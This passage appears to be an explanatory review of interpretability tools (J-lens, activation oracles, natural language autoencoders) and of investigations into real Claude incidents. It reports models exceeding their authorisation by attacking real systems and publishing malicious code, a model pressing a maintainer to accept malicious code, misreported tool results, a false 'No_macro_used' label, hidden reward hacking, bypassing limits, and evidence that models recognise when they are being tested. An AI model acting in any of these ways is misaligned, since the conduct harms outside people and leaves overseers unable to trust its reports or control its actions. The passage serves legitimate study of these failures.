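The J-lens can show only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" (text that tries to hijack a model with hidden instructions) shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. The readout also leaves out relations, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model has linked the eight legs to the spider. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers just predict the next token. Even in the layers between, the researchers sometimes can't make sense of the top words.

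Later work has improved the lens without removing these basic limits. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changes how derivatives pass backwards through the model, which reduces errors and makes readouts at early layers clearer. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026 as a preliminary result, builds on this. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out tokens that appear for no good reason. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It still uses one matrix per layer and outputs a list of tokens.

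The evidence from small models is less encouraging. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about a failed replication on GPT-2, found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The replication used at most 150 text sequences instead of 1,000 prompts, and GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models, so it's unclear whether the result applies to them. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, also on LessWrong, treats the J-space as a useful approximation of the space the model thinks in. Anthropic's researchers likewise call the lens approximate and incomplete.

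### From activation oracles to unprompted text

Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. One way to get sentences about a model's activations is to train another language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about them. The training is supervised, so researchers need examples with known answers. For example, they might tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer "quantum mechanics" when asked about the topic.

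Oracles can be unreliable outside such examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented a reason to do with memorable brand names. A question also gives the oracle a hint. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess a plausible answer without finding anything in the activation.

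Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed NLAs partly to avoid this problem. An NLA receives no question and needs no labelled answers. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers can't check a description of it directly. Instead, they train a second copy of the model to rebuild the activation from the description, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

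The NLA's verbaliser is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed instruction in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the description and produces a vector. Training tries to minimise the squared distance between this vector and the original:

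$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(x)}\, \big\|\, x - R(z) \,\big\|^2$$

Here $x$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbaliser $V$, and $R$ is the reconstructor. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}\,/\,\mathbb{E}\|x - \bar{x}\|^2$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of 0 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

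At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model might be using to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This usually explains 0.3–0.4 of the variance. The main training then repeats these steps:

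1. Record activations while the model reads text, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector.
4. Reward the verbaliser according to how close the vector is to the original, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the warm start.
5. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions and activations.

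By the end of training, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explained 60–80% of the variance. The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the main training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 2,000-token answer would take about a million tokens for a single layer.

### The rabbit and the mouse

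Claude Opus 4.6 continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes at the end of the first line. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to Opus 4.6 at the same point, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Opus had already planned the rhyme. The description also quoted lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

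To test the idea of a plan, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, \|x\|\, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The strength of the change is set by $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was large enough, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common ones. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where Lindsey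 and colleagues had located the planning.

The result is decent evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but it doesn't verify the rest of the description. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made the model more likely to output "mouse" anywhere.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description of one token in the formula so that even numbers were penalised, and added the resulting difference to the activation. Opus gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the description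 captures what the model believes about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) favours a weaker reading, in which the intervention may work much like an extra line in the prompt announcing the penalty. In that case, the experiment shows that the internal state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief.

### How much of the text is false?

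NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are invented claims that sound plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about the text were true, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) gives the rates as 64% for claims about the theme, 28% for claims about people or other named things, and 24% for details. The false claims are usually related to the text. For example, on a passage about Korean royal history, the NLA named a real historical source that the passage didn't mention.

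In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They split each description into claims and had a language model check each claim against the text. They also tested whether a reader who saw only the description could answer questions about the text's topic, tone and grammar, and pick out its real continuation from ten candidates.

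| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Questions about the text answered correctly | Real continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The descriptions are useful even though most of their claims fail the check. A description can get every name wrong and still convey that the text is a biography in the past tense. A claim would also fail the check if it correctly reported something the model had inferred but the text didn't state.

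More training doesn't solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, confabulation rose as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because these are more often true. Deleting a true claim also worsens the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether any one claim is true. All these checks concern claims about the text, and claims about what the model was thinking have nothing comparable to be checked against.

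### Why training allows false descriptions

The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable, so the verbaliser could develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

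But ordinary meaning can identify an activation without describing it correctly, which is Šekrst and Geld's central objection. Similarly, a library catalogue number is enough to find a book but doesn't describe its plot. Successful reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation, but it doesn't show that the text's claims are true.

Zhang and Turner showed the problem by training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from a warm start in which Claude had been told to make only false statements. After the main training, the NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 of a normally trained NLA, yet 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. The false descriptions probably scored well partly because they usually quoted the last token correctly. An NLA trained to describe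 only the end of the text reached 0.67, so the other paragraphs of a description seem to add little to the score.

Training did remove some false content. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description. The verbaliser stopped writing it within the first 12% of the main training, probably because it took space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text can remain after training because they may still help identify the activation.

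Lek and colleagues found another weakness in the loss. Many activations may fit the same description. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit description $z$, the lowest expected error that any reconstructor can achieve is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it to left or right is informative, but it earns no reward because the average of those two activations is zero, the same as the average of all four. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up, so the verbaliser is rewarded for ruling out candidates that the noise leaves open. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of confabulation. It still rewards descriptions for predicting the activation, whether or not they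 are true.

Training can also reward true claims and penalise false ones, with a language model as the judge. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that doing this during a short final phase of training made the claims much more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the reward doesn't directly improve claims about the reasoning of the model being studied.

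### Is the verbaliser guessing from the prompt?

Even a true description might reveal nothing about the model. An activation contains a lot of information about the prompt, so the verbaliser, which is a capable language model, could roughly reconstruct the prompt and then predict how a model would process it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two earlier methods reveal information that is available only from a model's internal state, and not from reading the prompt or questioning the model. The tests used models with about 8 billion parameters. One method, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a prompt for a copy of the model that has had no extra training. The other, LIT, is an early activation oracle. In a standard test, the method has to name, for example, a country's currency from activations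 recorded while the target model read the country's name. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT was right 64% of the time and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also got 64% when given only the text, so the test can't show that either method reads anything beyond the prompt.

Li and colleagues then trained only one of the two models on the relevant facts. They first trained the target model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, such as a favourite food that doesn't exist. Neither method recovered any of the attributes from its activations. When they instead trained only the verbaliser on such biographies, it answered correctly in 12–50% of cases, though it should have scored zero if it reported only information from the target.

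These results don't transfer directly to NLAs, which Li and colleagues didn't test. An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the target, so the two begin with the same knowledge. It also receives one activation instead of the whole prompt, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect makes elaborate guessing harder. But they acknowledge that the verbaliser could still infer things the activation doesn't encode, and they mainly respond by checking important findings by other means. For example, NLA descriptions suggested why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the researchers then found faulty training data that fitted the explanation.

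They also checked more systematically whether an NLA can detect that a model suspects it is being tested. Descriptions contained signs of suspicion in 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The rate rose or fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and it tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. So the descriptions reflect some internal difference between tests and real use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond the same way, so the checks don't establish that the state is a suspicion of being tested.

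Bazzani and Mossing have the most direct evidence that NLAs do more than repeat the prompt. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language, giving it either the text itself or NLA descriptions of 4–8 of its own activations on that text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen couldn't or wouldn't report after reading the text. The experiment doesn't show whether Qwen had already drawn the conclusion or the verbaliser drew it from clues in the activation. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage of the descriptions may be small when the model under study is also a strong reader.

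### Can a readout predict what would change the answer?

Someone who asks why a model gave an answer usually wants to know what made it give that answer rather than another. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readouts help with this. The researchers searched for surprising behaviour in models' responses to real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called `randomNum(max, min)` and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers replaced the misleading parameter names with "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30.

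Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder for the model under study. For both models studied, none of these tools made Opus's predictions more accurate than they were with the transcript alone. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

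The readouts influenced the predictions, but they misled about as often as they helped. They nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had NLA text stating that the relevant part of the prompt caused it. An NLA description can therefore support the claim that the model was representing a certain theme at a certain token, especially if the theme recurs nearby. It can also suggest a cause, but an experiment has to confirm it.

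A better NLA may not change this. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions could reveal if a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes they tried to the method helped. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Anyone who can run the model can find this out more directly by removing the hint and asking again.

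## What have laboratories established when they investigated a real output?

Developers who want to know why their own model did something strange can read its activations, rerun it on an edited prompt, and search its training data. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published several investigations that combine such methods. Some findings are only correlations between an internal state and an output. Others identify a cause, because the investigators changed something and the model's behaviour changed with it. None of the investigations traces every step from prompt to answer and tests each one.

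### English prompts answered in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. While auditing the model before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a transcript that ended in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a native Russian speaker.

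NLA descriptions contain too much invented material for one transcript to prove anything, so the researchers searched the descriptions of five transcripts for the names of languages. The model had switched to a different language in each: Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions named the right language well before the model wrote a word of it and rarely named other foreign languages, so the NLA wasn't just mentioning foreign languages at random. This is still a correlation, because all five transcripts ended in a switch. The same descriptions might also appear on prompts that the model answers in English.

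To test whether the user's mention of vodka had prompted the answer in the Russian transcript, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. The descriptions had also referred to Russian before the model reached that word. The test rules out one possible cause but doesn't identify the cue that the model responded to.

Because the model seemed to settle on a language from so little evidence, the researchers suspected a fault in its training. They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for hints of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

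### Training data as an explanation

The faulty pairs explain why the model had this tendency at all. They are a single cause for the behavior in five languages, and they show the developer what to repair. Anyone with access to the dataset can confirm that the pairs exist, but there is no direct way to check an NLA's explanation that the model took the user to be Russian.

But the pairs don't explain how the model got from this prompt to a Russian reply, or why it switched languages here when it answered other English prompts in English. The match between the data and the behaviour also doesn't prove that one caused the other. To test that, a developer could retrain the model without the pairs and see whether the switching stopped.

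Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model whose behaviour had a known cause, planted by other researchers. Those researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit most of the biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents then had to find the cause of its odd behaviour.

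Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without seeing any training data. Agents that could search only the early training data, where the documents were, often found the documents almost immediately, and an NLA gave these agents no advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and mostly looked there, and an NLA did help them. The choice of layer also mattered, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often included particular biases but never the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

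### The tool that returned 492

The audit of Opus 4.6 also found that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user gave it a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 in advance and went back to that answer instead of using the tool's. They referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive the user.

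They then made an attribution graph, which supported the first part of this reading. Features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem. When Opus gave its final answer, it attended to both its own earlier result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. Agreement between two quite different methods is better evidence than either alone. But the graph only estimates how much each feature contributed. A direct test would be to suppress the early "491" and see whether Opus then reported 492.

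The conclusion about deception is weaker because it depends on what the NLA text left out. In another test by the team, Opus wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the NLA descriptions of the tokens right next to that remark didn't mention the suspicion. If an NLA can miss something the model is writing down, the absence of deceptive themes before the answer is poor evidence that the model wasn't planning to deceive. The evidence also doesn't show why Opus failed to tell the user about the conflict, the omission that made its report misleading.

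### What did Claude Mythos 5 believe?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network and were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the real internet.

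Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that real systems installed. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the information it had received during the exercise, one piece at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning in about 1% of cases. The model could therefore recognise the evidence,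 but something in the context changed how it interpreted that evidence.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. That difference suggests the answers did not simply report a belief.

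Anthropic then looked for doubts that the model had not expressed, using two tools:

- The template lens (T-lens) measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.
- NLA descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) for which the model's reasoning called it simulated.

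Anthropic calls these results "inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal beliefs. Even that may overstate the evidence from the NLA figure, because Anthropic reports it without a matched control. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one description, a "real" checkout page had loaded, which could simply mean that the page worked.

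The NLA also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations. Anthropic counted 103 of 2,430 such answers (4%), requiring the theme to appear on at least ten tokens in at least three of five NLA samples. But in those answers the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, so, as Anthropic points out, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just summarise the text.

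### Editing the transcript

Experiments with edited transcripts gave much clearer results about what affected the model's actions. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before, so its actions didn't depend much on whether it acknowledged that the target might be real.

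Mythos 5 did change its behaviour after a stronger edit. When one line of output stated explicitly that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns. The model may stop only when it is certain, or it may follow the explicit statement it read most recently. Another experiment gives some support to the second possibility. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

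In a different incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised that its target was a real company, so the researchers compared the effects of adding evidence that the company was real and evidence that the model lacked permission. In reruns of the original transcript, Opus 4.7 accessed or attacked the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions only read data. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The researchers could therefore establish, without needing access to the model's activations, that it acted as it did largely because nothing in its context contradicted the assumption that it had permission.

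The third incident involved an unreleased research model that stopped its attack after noticing the name of a real company. When the researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when they changed the name to a fictional one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real. Recognising a real company therefore made stopping possible but usually wasn't enough, so any explanation of why the model stopped on the original run has to include a good deal of chance.

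The same model had begun to search for other targets when its assigned one shut down. The researchers reran the episode from that point with a new instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty. It ended the task within four turns every time, so it had originally continued partly because it lacked that option.

All these reruns begin partway through a transcript, after the model has chosen a direction, and another Claude model simulates the responses of the outside systems, so they may not reproduce what would have happened in the original environment. Anthropic says it trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting that kind of evidence. This is surprising after July's mistake. The reruns at least compare the model with itself under different conditions, so their conclusions don't require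 it to report its beliefs honestly.

Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for the source of its biased reasoning, as it had for the Russian replies, but found no single root cause. Examples of biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour, but they didn't become more common during training. Adding training exercises aimed at good conduct still reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

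### An outside investigation

AISI found similar behaviour in its own security tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get a software maintainer unconnected with the test to accept malicious code. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas".

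Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this apparent mistake caused the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The AISI researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every sample after 16 edits.

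They then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly had an effect, unlike the evidence about the maintainer.

This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information about who the maintainer was. Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches the conclusion that lets it continue. As evidence, they list 15 kinds of justification that they consider clearly invalid, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers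 present motivated reasoning as a hypothesis. It rests on the model's behaviour and written reasoning, and neither shows how the bias arises inside the model.

They also suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They left this question open because testing it would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. Newer models behaved better in both organisations' tests, but the organisations differ on why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

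Anthropic has published less evidence about the causes of some milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude wrongly submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. The company withheld details to protect the organisations involved. According to a 2026 summary on the PyTorch Korea forum, Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that the model bypasses a limit instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The label doesn't explain why the model does this. Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases. Rerunning the tasks with rewritten instructions could test this.

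### Findings that rest on interpretability alone

Across these investigations, researchers determined what made a model act by editing the prompt or transcript. Interpretability alone mainly supports claims about what a model was privately thinking, such as that Opus 4.6 had not planned to deceive its user and that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. Another such claim concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. During training, its instructions prohibited macros, a way of automating code, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The label is visibly false, but only NLA descriptions suggested that the model meant it to mislead whoever graded its work.

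Editing a prompt can't easily settle claims like these, because an edit that changes the relevant internal state may also change the model's behaviour in other ways. A more direct test would change that state itself. If researchers strengthened the signal that the internet was real and Mythos 5 stopped more often, that would show the signal could influence its decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar when they edited an NLA description to change whether Opus 4.6 chose odd or even numbers. In the incident transcripts, Anthropic used its interpretability tools only to read the model's activations, so it remains unknown whether the doubts, if they existed, affected what Mythos 5 did.

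## Can the model's own written reasoning serve as the explanation?

When users want to know why a model gave an answer, they read its chain of thought or ask it for a written explanation afterwards. They rarely see an attribution graph or an NLA description, and some products show only a summary of the chain of thought. Anthropic's investigators put more trust in written reasoning than in their interpretability tools, even though Mythos 5 had kept describing real systems as simulated.

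There is a good reason to take a chain of thought seriously, which is that it can help produce the answer. A model can complete only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to output a token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model then reads that result as input for every later token. If $q$ is the question, $r$ the written reasoning and $a$ the answer, then

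$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this particular reasoning, and the second is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. If the second factor varies with $r$, the reasoning affects the answer. If it doesn't, the reasoning has no effect, however convincing it sounds. Even reasoning that affects the answer may not be a faithful explanation of it, because the model may respond to the words differently from a human reader, and at every token it also does a lot of computation that it never writes down.

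### Measuring the effect of one step

Researchers can test a single step by resampling. They keep the reasoning up to and including sentence $s_i$, let the model finish many times, and count how often it reaches the original answer. They then cut the text just before $s_i$ and do the same. The effect of the sentence is

$$P(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_i) - P(a \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model reaches the answer in 90 of 100 runs with the sentence and 60 of 100 without it. The estimated effect is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. A small effect is harder to interpret, because the sentence may be irrelevant or the model may nearly always write something equivalent when the sentence is removed.

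In Anthropic's reruns of the cybersecurity incidents, a statement inserted into the research model's reasoning reliably stopped its attack, but Mythos 5's acknowledgements that a target might be real had little effect on its actions.

### How written reasoning can mislead

The model may settle on its answer before it writes the reasoning. Explanations requested after the answer always carry this risk, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly said it had added two numbers by carrying the 1. Reasoning written before the answer can have the same problem. One sign is that the answer stays the same whatever reasoning the model writes, but this also happens on easy questions, where any sensible reasoning leads to the same answer.

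The reasoning may also leave out something that influenced the answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested for this by adding hints to questions. If a model changes its answer when a hint is added, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. As the study's title indicates, models don't always do so. Such an omission is hard to spot by reading, because every sentence in the reasoning may be true.

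Finally, the model may carry out steps without writing them down. This can be harmless, since people skip obvious steps too, but if the decisive step is missing, the text does not explain the answer.

Hint tests have become less useful as models have improved. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests based on tricking a model or catching its reasoning errors become less informative once models stop making those mistakes. If a model ignores the hint, the test can't show whether its written reasoning is faithful, and that reasoning may still omit other influences on the answer. The paper quotes Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company conceded that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

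### Training that hid the shortcuts

Training can make omissions more common. Direct evidence comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. It looked for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

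During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training signal no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change.

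At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning had some value. But someone reading a single answer could infer much less from a transcript that mentioned no hack, because the model might not have used one or might have learned not to write about it.

Developers can also train on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of this kind. How far to trust a model's written reasoning therefore depends partly on its training history, which users can't inspect.

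Reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to hack their tasks during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, a standard term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. Those models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model would have written about solving the problem honestly, so the penalty preserved that style of text while the behaviour changed. This is worse than an omission because the reader gets a detailed account of something the model didn't do.

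### Hard problems with no working shown

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One of those properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

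This matters for explanation even when a model writes out its reasoning. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve silently, some of the computation has to pass through the text, so the text is likely to contain at least part of the reasoning that produced the answer. But the model need not rely on what it writes when it could have solved the problem silently. As the silent limit rises from six minutes to 40, more of the questions people ask fall below it.

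OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of this trend. Part of the answer is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \ln p(w_k \mid w_{<k})\Big)$$

Here $w_k$ is token $k$ in a text of $N$ tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after their initial training on text reason better without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. Developers can't easily avoid this side effect, because the whole aim of the initial training is to lower perplexity.

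Some architectural changes have the same effect. The post by draganover cites reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes each token through the same layers several times. Looping lets the model compute more steps in a row before it has to write anything.

OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies. They test what a model can do without writing out its steps, but a model that can solve a problem that way may still have used its written steps to reach a particular answer.

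### Can a model choose what its reasoning shows?

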